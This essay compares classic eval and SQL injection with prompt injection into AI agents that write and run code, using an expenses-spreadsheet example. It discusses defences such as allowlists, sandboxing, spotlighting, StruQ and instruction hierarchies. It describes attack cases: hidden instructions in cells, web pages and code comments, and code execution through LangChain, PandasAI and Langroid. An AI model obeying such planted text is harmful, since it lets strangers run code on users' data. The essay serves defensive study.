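# Eval injection as a precedent for prompt injection into agents that run generated code: string sanitising and capability restriction

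## Interpreters, agents and the two kinds of injection

Eval injection is a software flaw in which untrusted text reaches a function, such as `eval`, that runs text as program code. Whoever wrote the text then decides part of what the program does. The American non-profit MITRE has listed the flaw as *CWE-95* in its catalogue of software weaknesses since 2006, and the entry's April 2026 version marks the flaw as "Often Prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products.

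Prompt injection, a newer problem, happens when untrusted text in a language model's input makes the model act on a stranger's instructions. Both problems can occur together in AI agents that write and run programs, because text the agent reads can change the code it writes. The two main remedies for eval injection are cleaning the text and limiting what the code can do, and both seem as if they should work for agents too.

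### Running text as code

An interpreter is software that runs a program written as text. Its parser first splits the text into pieces according to the programming language's grammar and works out how they fit together. Given `3 + 4`, the parser finds two numbers with an addition between them, and the interpreter adds them. If the same characters are inside quotation marks, the parser treats them as a piece of text five characters long. Whether text is data or instructions therefore depends on the parser's exact rules.

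Programmers normally finish writing a program before anyone runs it, but `eval` lets a program run new code while it is already running. It takes a string, parses it, compiles it into the interpreter's internal form, evaluates it and returns the result. Lisp had such a function in 1958, and Python, JavaScript, PHP, Perl and Ruby all have one now. Python also has `exec`, which runs whole statements, whereas `eval` computes a single expression. Programmers use `eval` because it is convenient. Real Python's *Python's eval()*, a tutorial for programmers, uses it to build a calculator that works out whatever formula the user types, which is easy because the interpreter can already read arithmetic.

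MITRE illustrates eval injection with a short Python script that asks for a list of numbers and adds them up. The script passes the user's answer to `eval`, which converts the text into a Python list but would also run a command to erase the current directory. MITRE's repaired version replaces `eval` with code that splits the answer at the commas and converts each piece to an integer. A piece that can't be converted produces an error.

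Security engineers already knew all this, but Python's documentation long carried no warning about it. A contributor, DanielRuf (2024), noticed the omission after reading a blog post about code injection caused by generative AI, and reported it in May 2024. Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra then added a caution that begins, "This function executes arbitrary code."

Now suppose that a company keeps its expenses in a spreadsheet that strangers can edit. Suppliers type their own amounts into one column, and at the end of the month somebody wants the total. An ordinary program does the sum, and its author has taken the shortcut of passing each cell to `eval`. The path from a stranger's text to its effect is short:

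1. A stranger types something into a cell.
2. The program reads the cell and passes its contents to `eval`.
3. The parser inside `eval` finds code there, and the interpreter runs it.
4. The code has an effect on whatever the program can reach, such as files, passwords or the network.

The program could sanitise the text before step 3, which means changing or rejecting it so that a later interpreter will not treat it as instructions. A very simple example is a check that rejects any cell containing something other than a number.

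Before step 4, whoever runs the program could use capability restriction, which limits harm by never giving code the power to cause it, whatever the code contains. If the program can only read this one spreadsheet, a command in a cell to delete the company's files will run and fail. The stranger can still make the total wrong, so the restriction limits the damage without preventing the injection.

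MITRE's first recommendation, to rewrite the program without `eval`, does not fit neatly under either string sanitising or capability restriction. It looks like a change in how the program handles text, but it works by removing the program's ability to run a cell as code. The author of a program that adds up numbers could usually do without `eval`, but this is much less of an option for the builder of an agent.

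### Models, tools and the harness

On its own, a language model only takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model has no memory between calls and no loop, and that it stops after answering one prompt. In a working product, the prompt usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the request concerns.

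An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. A tool is anything the agent uses to reach outside the model, such as a web search, a database, a file system or a code interpreter. The model can only request the use of a tool, by producing text in an agreed format ("run this program"). Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Hugging Face also records a broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model, and this suits questions of security better.

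Capability restriction suits agents because a model's output can't delete files until other software runs it. The United Nations University (UNU) report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* therefore places prompt injection among the risks of the harness, alongside tools with more access than their task requires. UNU considers such risks hard to manage through controls on the model alone, because they arise when software acts on the model's output.

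### How prompt injection got its name

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed an instruction in that sentence. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection". In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) pointed out that developers used GPT-3 by joining a string containing a fixed instruction to whatever the user had typed, which web programmers already knew could cause this kind of problem.

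SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. SQL injection is possible when a program builds a query by joining a fixed fragment to text that a visitor entered, such as a name. If that text contains SQL, it can change the query. A parameterised query prevents this by giving the database the query and the name separately, so that the name cannot become part of the command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data.

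Four days later Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added a note to the first post, saying that separate parameters were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on the models of the day. Some specialists now think the name itself is a mistake. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison with SQL injection leads developers to expect a complete fix that may never come. He would rather they worked on limiting what the system can do.

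In Goodside's examples, the person typing into the model was also the attacker. This is direct prompt injection, which on its own can look like a user tricking his own software. Indirect prompt injection is more serious. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker could leave instructions in a web page, an email or a file for somebody else's model to read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden sentence telling the model to approve it. The recruiter, who is the user here, never sees that sentence.

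Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on their own GPT-4 chat application, which had mock tools for search, email and memory, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions in an invisible part of the page steered the chat, in most cases for the rest of the session. The researchers also attacked GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, by putting instructions in a comment inside a software package. This attack was possible but fragile, and much less effective in larger programs.

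Greshake and colleagues concluded from this that a model processing untrusted text is comparable to a computer executing arbitrary code. The comparison seems a little strong for a chatbot. A model only produces text, and unless that text misleads its reader, harm depends on what the harness does with it. The comparison is close to literal when the harness runs the model's output as a program.

### The same spreadsheet with an agent

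Suppose the company replaces its old program with an assistant. When someone in accounts asks it to total the amounts column, the assistant writes a few lines of Python, and the harness runs them and returns the answer. The spreadsheet is the same as before, and its contents still come from the same strangers.

1. A stranger types something into a cell, this time perhaps a sentence in English.
2. The harness reads the spreadsheet and puts its contents into the prompt, beside the user's request. It could clean the text at this point. It could also leave the cells out, since a model can write code to total a column from the column's name alone.
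3. The model produces code. If the sentence in the cell has influenced it, the code does something other than add, or something besides adding.
4. The harness passes the generated code to an interpreter. Here there is a second chance to clean: the harness could inspect the code and reject anything suspicious.
5. The code runs and has its effect. As with `eval`, whoever operates the system could have withheld power beforehand, for instance by running the code in a sandbox, a boundary enforced from outside the program, with no network and no files except the spreadsheet.

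The new path has more places for a defence than the old one, but it is worse in two ways. First, the stranger on the old path had to write valid code, and the programmer knew exactly which parser would read it. Now a sentence in any language may be enough, and the stranger's words need never reach the interpreter, because the model writes new code in response to them. Second, passing a cell to `eval` was a shortcut that the programmer could have avoided, whereas the assistant is meant to run generated code.

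This path existed in real software by April 2023, when MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) recorded that prompt injection into the mathematics component of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, could run arbitrary code through Python's `exec`. A year later *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report from Germany's federal office for information security, used much the same arrangement to explain the danger. In its example, a web application takes a mathematical problem in plain words, a model writes code to solve it, and the application executes the code. A malicious user could word the problem so that the code encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

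PandasAI, a Python library, is closer to the spreadsheet. It uses a model to turn questions about tables of data into Python or SQL, then runs the code to answer them. CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), an advisory from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that anyone with access to the chat could use prompt injection to run code with the privileges of the PandasAI process. Researchers at NVIDIA had got past the library's restrictions. According to CERT/CC, the library "implicitly trusted" the code that its agent generated. The developers responded with a choice of security settings and a sandbox, a mix of the two remedies.

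In all three cases the attacker types the request. The best guide to attacks through text already in the cells is a vendor's own warning. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, the help page for an add-in that lets Claude models work on spreadsheets, says that instructions can be hidden in cells, formulas and comments. In tests, Anthropic found unusual cases in which such text could make the assistant leak sensitive information, alter financial records or delete data. The add-in can ask the user to approve risky operations, including formulas that run code or fetch external data. Even so, Anthropic advises against using it on any spreadsheet from an untrusted source. That advice is sensible, but following it would prevent an accounts department from using the assistant on its expenses sheet.

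*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count so far of how much of the trouble comes from generated code. Five researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each of 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Only 41 needed a model to act, and the rest were conventional flaws. In 20 of those 41, the model's output reached a function that runs code, such as `exec` or `eval`. Database queries written by the model and misuse of tools came next, with seven cases each. One of the flaws, in a toolkit called Langroid, would apply to the expenses sheet example. An attacker could get the agent to write a malicious expression for a calculation on a table, and the software passed that expression to an `eval` function.

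Forty-one flaws is a small number, and the count includes only flaws that people found and reported, which may be a poor guide to what attackers do. But just over half had the highest severity rating, and the largest group leads to the same functions that caused trouble before language models existed. Programmers have had decades to learn how to protect those functions. Did sanitising or capability restriction protect programs that used `eval`, and does the answer also apply to agents?

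## How eval injection works and when escaping stops it

MITRE's number-adding program is short enough to trace by hand. Slightly shortened, the line with the flaw reads:

```
numbers = eval(input("Numbers: "))
```

The rest of the program adds each item in `numbers` to a running total called `sum`, then prints the items and the total. If the user types `3, 4`, Python reads the comma-separated numbers as a simple list, and the program prints a total of 7.

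Suppose instead that the user types `len("hello"), 2`. In Python, `len` counts the characters in a piece of text. The programmer never meant to offer users this function, but the text is valid Python, so `eval` calls `len`, gets 5, and the program again prints a total of 7. This input is harmless, but the user chose a function and the program ran it. The same line of code would also run a function that deletes files.

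MITRE's repair, which splits the answer and converts each piece without `eval`, amounts to one line:

```
numbers = [int(item) for item in input("Numbers: ").split(",")]
```

The function that does the converting, `int`, can't call other functions, so `len("hello")` only produces an error. A stranger can still type anything, but the program will get only whole numbers or an error. The program also no longer accepts `2 * 3` or, in this form, an expense of 12.50. Fedora's *The Python Programming Language*, part of a guide to secure coding, recommends `int` for whole numbers and `float` for numbers with a decimal point.

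### Injection without special characters

Some injections rely on punctuation, such as a stray quotation mark or semicolon, to let the attacker's text break out of its place. MITRE's other example works this way. A web script written in Perl changes the settings in a configuration file. Each request names an action, which should be `add`, `set` or `delete`. The script inserts that word into the name of a function and passes the resulting line to `eval`, which saves the programmer from writing a separate case for each function. But a visitor can send text that completes the function call early and adds a second command after it. The rest of the original line then causes an error, but only after the second command has run.

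A filter that rejected punctuation would stop this. But MITRE notes that some flaws can be exploited without special characters, such as when the attacker only has to name a function that takes no arguments. Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, describe a program that adds the brackets of a function call to a word the user enters, so an attacker can run a function by entering its name in plain letters.

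Even the adding program has this problem. If the user types `sum, 2`, Python reads `sum` as the program's own variable, which still holds 0, and the program prints 0 and 2 as the items. The user has now seen the value of a variable inside the program. This value isn't secret, but another program might keep a password in a variable.

### Two definitions of injection

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gave the first formal definition of this kind of attack. It deals mainly with SQL and starts from the parser, which turns a query into a tree. The whole query is the root, its clauses are the branches, and single words and symbols are the leaves.

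Let *U* be the set of grammatical forms that the programmer permits users to supply, such as numbers or quoted text. An input is legitimate if the query's parse tree has a node of a form in *U* whose leaves together make up exactly that input. The query is an attack if it parses but at least one of its inputs is not legitimate.

The paper's main example is an online store page that lists a customer's saved credit cards. The page builds a query for cards with a certain owner and a certain type, where the type is a number. If the visitor sends `2`, the query's tree has a number node that covers the input exactly. An attacker can instead send `2` followed by an alternative condition that is always true, which makes the page display every card number in the database. This input spreads across two branches of the tree, so no single node covers exactly that text.

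Su and Wassermann implemented the definition in a tool called SQLCHECK. It marks where each input starts and ends, keeps those marks as the application builds the query, and parses the result with a grammar that allows marks only around permitted forms. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages, using attacks that another research group had compiled from security advisories and similar sources. SQLCHECK blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate queries. Each check took about 3 milliseconds.

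However, nobody had designed those attacks to beat SQLCHECK. The marks were random four-letter strings, and Su and Wassermann acknowledged that an attacker could find them by trying every combination. They proposed escaping any copy of a mark that appeared in an input.

Ray and Ligatti objected to the definition. A function call such as `len("hello")` is a complete grammatical form, so a single node covers it exactly, and it passes the test unless the programmer has left function calls out of *U*. Su and Wassermann restricted *U* in their trials to literals (values written out in full), names and arithmetic expressions, but Ray and Ligatti argue that an engineer has no clear way to know which forms to allow. The problem is worse for a bare `eval`, because the user's text is the whole program and the root of the tree always covers it. With no restriction on *U*, nothing a user typed into MITRE's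 adding program would count as an attack.

The test can also reject harmless input. Suppose an application joins a file name and extension that the user supplied inside one pair of quotation marks. Neither piece is a complete literal, so SQLCHECK reports an attack, although the user supplied only text.

Ray and Ligatti's own definition depends on whether the interpreter still has anything to work out. A closed value is a finished result with no variables left to look up, such as `7`, `'Smith'` or `TRUE`. Every symbol in a program that is not part of a closed value is code. An injection occurs when at least one symbol copied from untrusted input is used as code. For a finished program *p*, with *p<sub>i</sub>* as its symbol at position *i*, the condition is

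*there is some i such that p<sub>i</sub> came from untrusted input and p<sub>i</sub> is code.*

By this definition `7` is harmless, but `len("hello")` is an injection because Python still has to call the function, and so is `sum` because Python still has to look up the variable. Ray and Ligatti's definition disagreed with SQLCHECK's on eight of eleven sample queries, though Ray and Ligatti chose the samples. Their definition seems better for `eval`, since it gives the right answer for the adding program without a list of permitted forms.

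The definition doesn't consider what the programmer intended, though. Remote users of phpMyAdmin, a database management tool, type in SQL for it to pass on, and a translator between programming languages has to copy parts of the user's code. Both produce injections by this definition, but their programmers would not usually regard them as attacks. The assistant that totals the expenses sheet is similar, because its harness is supposed to run code that somebody else has written.

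The word "copied" also limits the basic definition. If a program capitalises the user's text and then uses it as a function name, it has transformed the symbols, so the definition no longer applies. Ray and Ligatti therefore add a wider definition that covers the results of any calculation on the input. Their widest definition, code interference, covers any case where a change in untrusted input can change the resulting code, even if every symbol of that code comes from the program itself. Generated code needs one of these wider definitions because it need not contain any of the untrusted input. But code interference also covers reasonable programs. In one of Ray and Ligatti's examples, a bank customer asks for a balance in another currency, and the application changes its query by adding a multiplication, as its designer intended.

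### What escaping needs

Applications have to treat untrusted text in some way before putting it into code. Ray and Ligatti proved that if an application always copies some untrusted input unchanged into a query, and at least one non-empty input gives a valid query, then another input will inject code. The proof takes each kind of value the input could be part of (quoted text, a number, or a keyword such as `TRUE`) and constructs an input that finishes the value, adds code and leaves the query valid. They proved this for a simplified version of SQL and expect the method to work for other languages.

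Escaping changes input text so that the parser reads it as data rather than code. In SQL, a text value such as a name goes between single quotation marks, so the apostrophe in O'Brian would end the value early. An application could forbid apostrophes, but it would then reject valid names. Escaping writes the apostrophe twice, and the parser reads the pair as one apostrophe inside the name, so the whole name remains a single value whatever the user types.

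Escaping works on every possible input only if the parser has a fixed grammar, the programmer knows the text's position in that grammar, and that position takes only data.

The grammar matters because escaping has to cover every character that the parser treats as special. *Synode* (Staicu, Pradel and Livshits, 2018) describes a JavaScript module that puts its input between double quotation marks in a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The module escapes double quotation marks in the input, but it lets through another character that the shell treats as special even inside double quotation marks.

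Escaping also fails if the check and the parser place the end of a string at different points. MITRE lists such a flaw in a program that reads EXIF data, the details a camera stores in a photograph. The program's check located the end of a string incorrectly, and attackers exploited this to get code into `eval`. MITRE also warns programmers not to decode text again after checking it, because doing so can restore characters that the check would have rejected.

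The online store shows why the programmer has to know where in the code an input will go. Its page escaped quotation marks in both the customer's name and the card type. That protected the name, which went between quotation marks. The card type was a number with no quotation marks around it, so an attacker could inject code there without using a quotation mark, even though the escaping function worked correctly.

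The Perl script makes the visitor's word part of a function's name, which Perl reads as code. Escaping can't turn the word into data, because it changes only how the word is spelled.

Plain `eval` has the same defect. A programmer could put quotation marks around the user's text and escape everything between them. `eval` would then safely return the text `3, 4`, which the program already had and can't add up. Escaping makes `eval` safe here only by making it useless, which is probably why Staicu and colleagues found no standard sanitiser for `eval`, although they found six JavaScript modules for escaping shell commands.

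A parameterised query meets all three conditions without the programmer having to escape anything. Su and Wassermann explain that each value has a placeholder, or bind variable, where a literal would go, so the database treats whatever the placeholder holds as a literal. The database uses its own grammar, so no escaping function has to reproduce it, and the placeholder fixes the position and accepts only a value. If an attacker sends the online store an always-true condition as the card type, the database treats it as a card type and doesn't evaluate it.

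Placeholders can't help an application that needs more than values from its users. Bugzilla, a tool for tracking software faults, lets people save search conditions for use in later queries. A condition has to act as code in the query, and a placeholder would turn it into text. SQLCHECK can handle this case because a programmer can add conditions to *U*, but the check then blocks only input that isn't a condition, so a harmful condition still gets through.

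### Repairs for eval, from best to worst

Stephen Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, lists two ways to keep data from running as code: prepared statements, the usual form of parameterised query, and a language with no `eval`. Few programmers can choose a language for that reason, but many can remove `eval` from a program. Removing it is the best repair because it leaves nowhere for the user's text to run as code.

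Avoiding `eval` is often easy, too. Programmers often use it to look something up under a name built while the program is running. *The Eval that Men Do* (Richards, Hammer and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that chooses a message by joining the user's input to the first part of a variable's name and evaluating the result. JavaScript's square brackets can do the same lookup without `eval`. In `messages[name]`, the input is only a label to search for, so an unexpected label finds the wrong message or none.

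If `eval` has to stay, the next best repair is to accept only input known to be good. MITRE recommends an allowlist that strictly follows the program's specification. A program that expects a colour should reject "boat", even though the word consists of ordinary letters. The check also has to cover the whole input. Ray and Ligatti describe an application that accepts a function name if it starts with `Math`, which also lets in anything attached after a legitimate beginning. For the Perl script, the allowlist would contain only three words, so the script could call the three functions directly, without `eval`.

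A list of acceptable words doesn't work when the input is a large structure, such as lists inside other lists. A program can instead use a data-only parser, which reads values and cannot call functions. The usual choice in Python is `ast.literal_eval`, which rejects both `len("hello")` and `sum`. The core developer Nick Coghlan (2017) explained in *ast.literal_eval supports non-literals in Python 3* that it allows a few arithmetic operators only because negative and complex numbers need them. In one of his examples, harmless input still goes wrong because Python reads the date 2017-10-10 as a subtraction and turns it into 1997.

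MITRE now labels `literal_eval` a "Discouraged Common Practice" for untrusted input, although programmers often recommend it as the safe replacement for `eval`. The function doesn't run the user's code, but deeply nested input can use up the computer's memory or the interpreter's stack, the limited space where it keeps track of unfinished work, and crash the program. In 2019 an entry in the Python tracker, *Ideas for making ast.literal_eval() usable*, suggested that programs refuse input longer than 300 characters, but noted how awkward it would be if JSON, the most common format for exchanging data, were safe only below that length.

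MITRE's label is fair, but it isn't a good reason to return to `eval`. A supplier who can crash the program that totals the expenses is a nuisance, but letting a supplier run code is worse because it may give them the company's files. For plain numbers, `int` and `float` are enough, and they accept a much narrower range of input than either function.

The weakest repair is a denylist, which searches the text for dangerous words or characters and allows the rest. MITRE expects any such list to miss something, especially when the surrounding program changes, and advises against relying on one alone. To protect the adding program, the programmer would have to list every function that Python can reach, including `len`, and every variable worth reading. MITRE does see a use for denylists in detecting attacks. One could alert a company, for example, that a supplier has typed a shell command into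 the amounts column. Restricted modes, which take functions away from `eval` instead of searching for their names, have their own problems.

### How programs use eval

MITRE's entry lists the prevalence of eval injection flaws as "Undetermined" for all six programming languages it names. But two large studies of JavaScript show how often programmers use `eval` and how well they protect it.

Richards and colleagues modified a web browser to record every call to `eval`. In March 2011 they used each of the 100 most popular websites by hand for one to five minutes. They also had the browser load the 10,000 most popular sites automatically, once without further input and once with random clicks. They recorded 550,358 calls. Of the top 100 sites, 82% used `eval`, as did about half of the top 10,000.

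JSON and its close variants made up at most 37% of the calls to `eval`, although many researchers had assumed that websites used `eval` mainly to read JSON, because JavaScript had no built-in function for doing so when most of those sites were written. Much of the remaining use was unnecessary. For example, the German news site heute.de stored the version number of the visitor's Flash player, created ten more variables from it, and then ran `eval` in a loop over their names to recover the original number. In the sessions browsed by hand, 76% of the strings passed to `eval` fell into patterns that ordinary JavaScript could replace.

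About half of the strings in those sessions came entirely from the site's own code, so most likely no outsider influenced them. The popularity figures alone therefore don't show how often untrusted text reaches `eval`. Richards and colleagues had hoped to show that programmers could do without `eval`, but concluded that their data did not support this, because some uses, such as generating code, had no good substitute. A follow-up, *Eval begone!* (2012), addressed the narrower task of removing the replaceable calls semi-automatically.

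The second study looked at programs in which injected code can do more damage. JavaScript on a web page runs inside the browser's sandbox, but Node.js runs it directly on a computer, with access to files and the network. Staicu and colleagues searched 235,850 modules, the shared packages programmers use to build Node.js software, for calls to `eval` and to Node's `exec`, which passes text to the shell (unlike Python's function of the same name). They found 9,111 modules that called `eval` and 7,686 that called `exec`. The 15,604 modules that called at least one were under 7% of the total, but about 20% of all modules depended on one of the two functions, directly or through other modules.

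To find out how programmers protected these calls, the researchers read a random sample of 100 uses of `eval` and 50 of `exec`. In 58% of them, data that an attacker might control could reach the call. This count is generous, because the researchers treated all data from other modules as potentially hostile. Of the exposed calls, 90% had no protection. Another 9% used home-made checks based on regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and most of these checks were faulty. None used a ready-made sanitising module.

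The popular module growl displays notifications by building a shell command. Staicu and colleagues checked 100 modules that depended on it and found four that sanitised the text first. All four failed to handle the same feature of the shell's grammar. The researchers also reported 20 new flaws to the developers responsible. Most of the developers acknowledged the problem, but after several months they had completely fixed only three of the flaws. Part of the trouble was that module developers and users each thought the other should check the input.

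Staicu and colleagues built a tool, Synode, that protects a module at installation without the developer's help. Synode works backwards through the source code from each call to `eval` or `exec` and produces a template of the text the programmer wrote, with holes for outside data. About 37% of the calls had no holes and needed no check. For the rest, Synode parses the finished text at run time and compares the resulting syntax tree with the template. In a shell command, a hole may contain only literals. The rule for `eval` is looser and also allows variable names, which Ray and Ligatti would count as code.

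In tests on a selection of vulnerable modules, Synode stopped every attack and wrongly rejected just under 9% of harmless inputs. It can do this because the programmer wrote most of each command in advance, so the tool can determine which positions are for data and which grammar applies there.

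## Why text put into a prompt cannot be escaped

A SQL query can meet the three conditions for escaping: a fixed grammar, a known position for the text, and a position that takes only data. A language model doesn't process a prompt the way a database parses SQL, although the two can look similar because the harness also builds the prompt by joining strings.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model can process a prompt, software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model takes the whole list of numbers and calculates how likely every possible token is to come next. If the tokens so far are *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, it computes

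*P*(*x*<sub>n+1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>).

Software then picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

In the expenses assistant, the developer's instructions might be tokens 1 to 400, the user's request tokens 401 to 420, and the spreadsheet tokens 421 to 3,000. The model takes all of them as a single input. A parameterised query gives the database its values separately from the SQL, but the model has no separate input for data. Any token in the spreadsheet can affect the probability of any token in the generated code.

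Vendors of chat products reserve special tokens to mark where the developer's instructions end and where a user's message or a tool's result begins, and they train their models to treat these parts differently. Ordinary escaping works on these markers because the tokeniser follows fixed rules, so the harness can ensure that no text in a user's message or a tool's result becomes a reserved token. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue's entry for prompt injection, is therefore right to advise developers to keep markup tags and similar syntax out of user input.

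This stops a supplier from faking the end of the spreadsheet, but a sentence placed correctly between the markers can still change the code. The markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and they affect the model only as far as training has made it respond to them.

The prompt therefore fails all three conditions. A database reads every apostrophe by the same rules, which its manual states. Nobody can write such a manual for a model, because its response depends on billions of numbers set during training. MITRE tells developers to run each test several times, because the answers vary, and to test again whenever the vendor updates the model. The harness can identify exactly which tokens came from the spreadsheet. In SQL, that would be enough to keep the text from being read as code, but no position in a prompt forces the model to treat text as data.

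Suppose a supplier types "Add 10% for late payment" beside an amount. An honest supplier may be recording a fee that the contract allows, and a dishonest one may be trying to inflate the total, but both would type the same characters. In SQL, an apostrophe has a special role in the grammar and can be escaped by doubling it, but no character in this sentence has such a role. Putting quotation marks around the sentence shows only that somebody wrote it, and removing the spaces or translating it into French would not stop a capable model from understanding it.

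The harness could remove the sentence by deleting every letter in the spreadsheet, but that would also delete the suppliers' names and the descriptions of what the company bought. The amounts column would lose nothing of value, because its cells should hold only numbers. In that column, the `float` conversion that protects an ordinary program protects the prompt too.

### MITRE and the NCSC

MITRE and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) give advice on prompt injection that is hard to reconcile. MITRE lists it as a type of command injection, the family of flaws in which untrusted text changes a command. It rates sanitising user input as "High" in effectiveness, but rates writing the prompt so that the user's text is clearly distinct from the developer's as only "Moderate". David C of the NCSC has warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

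MITRE has a good example on its side. A program takes two identifiers from MITRE's own catalogue, such as CWE-77 and CWE-78, and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. A user can type an identifier followed by a request for a pirate poem, and the chatbot will then supply the explanation and the poem. MITRE repairs the program by checking each identifier against a pattern before building the prompt:

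```
cweRegex = re.compile("^CWE-\d+$")
```

The pattern accepts the letters CWE, a hyphen and one or more digits. A user can still ask about a weakness that doesn't exist, but can't fit a request for a poem into that format. The check is ordinary code with a fixed grammar, and it runs before the model receives anything, so it would work even if the model followed every instruction. It is an allowlist, like the ones MITRE recommends for `eval`. The builder of the expenses assistant could check amounts, dates and account codes in the same way.

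The consequences also support MITRE's classification. Of the four real flaws that MITRE gives as examples of prompt injection, two let an attacker run code. One was in a library that uses a model to write SQL and then code to display the results, and an attacker could make it run different Python instead. A developer who thinks of prompt injection as related to command injection will at least look for an interpreter that could run an attacker's code.

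The "High" rating is much harder to defend for free text. MITRE describes sanitising as keeping out "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters", which makes sense for a shell command but not for the supplier's sentence. In the same entry, MITRE acknowledges that a model often cannot tell which text in a prompt is malicious. It adds, in a note for people who classify flaws, that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause, such as trust in a third party's text. MITRE may therefore not have meant the rating to cover a sentence in somebody else's spreadsheet, but a developer who reads only the rating would not know this.

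MITRE's other example shows the weakness of relying on instructions. A joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first adds instructions telling the agent to refuse such requests, and considers the risk "significantly mitigated". But this protection still depends on the model following one piece of text over another, which was the original problem. MITRE then suggests leaving secrets out of the prompt. This is a much better repair, because the agent can't reveal a secret it doesn't have, and it is a small example of capability restriction.

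The rating was unchanged in version 4.20 of the catalogue, from April 2026, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The entry there still has the status "Incomplete" and gives the advice on sanitising twice, so a single word in it doesn't deserve much weight. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that version 5.0, in October, added fields for technical details and for how related weaknesses differ. Both seem well suited to prompt injection.

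Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that two years earlier the agency had said prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". The NCSC's David C now objects to the comparison. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can enforce that existing distinction. Some ARM processors do something similar in hardware by tagging memory according to its purpose. A model only predicts the next token, so he sees no existing distinction to enforce. He calls models "inherently confusable" and expects defences to make attacks rarer or less harmful without ending them.

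David C sees the history of SQL injection as a warning. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after about a decade of leaks. He fears that companies are now building language models into most of their applications in the same way.

His argument about tokens is slightly weaker than it seems, because a database also receives its queries and values as bytes, with no inherent difference between the bytes of a command and the bytes of a name. The database's software creates that difference, and training might create one in a model. But engineers can read the database's code and show that a value never becomes a command, while nobody can yet inspect a model and show that no sentence in a spreadsheet will ever alter the code it writes. Developers can train a model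 to resist injection and measure how often it fails, but only for the attacks they test.

MITRE and David C are mostly right about different inputs. A strict pattern fully protects a field with a short, fixed format. But an agent that reads emails, web pages or other people's source code needs the free text, and David C's advice is safer for that.

### Substitutes for escaping

Researchers have tried to give models something like the missing distinction between instructions and data, for example by marking the untrusted text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The harness can put delimiters around the text, put an unusual character between all the words, or encode the whole text, for example in base64, which represents any text using a small set of plain characters. In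 each case, the developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything marked.

Delimiters gave the least protection, partly because an attacker who learns what they are can imitate them. Encoding gave the most, but only the more capable models could decode the text reliably. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on how well the models did their tasks. David C notes that even putting outside text inside XML tags (labels in angle brackets) can help.

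Encoding the supplier's sentence does not escape it, though it looks much like escaping because it leaves no ordinary sentence in the prompt. The model has to decode the sentence to use it, which restores its meaning. Decoding text after checking it is a mistake with `eval` too.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) came closer to the separate parameters that Willison had hoped for. In their system, StruQ, a developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary software joins them with reserved tokens and removes any copy of those tokens from the data. The researchers trained models on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

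Against StruQ, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Stronger, automated attacks succeeded more often. On one model, StruQ cut the success rate of one such attack from 97% to 9%, but another still succeeded more than half the time. The software that removes reserved tokens is a true sanitiser and works on any input. The rest of StruQ relies on what the model has learned, and the successful attacks exploited that part.

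In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's instructions the highest priority, followed by the user's, and then text from tools and third parties. From training examples, the model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the task and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. The researchers reported that robustness improved by up to 63%, although the model also refused some harmless requests.

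Ranking helps most when the conflict is obvious, as when a web page contains an instruction to ignore the user. "Add 10% for late payment" conflicts less clearly with a request to total the amounts column, because the user might want the fee included. Coding agents face this difficulty all the time, because a program's installation guide consists of third-party instructions that the user may well want the agent to follow.

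A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the text first and flags anything resembling an injection. The harness can then drop the text or ask a person about it. Detectors are easy to add because they leave the main model unchanged. Simple ones search for a denylist of known phrases. David C warns against relying on denylists because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

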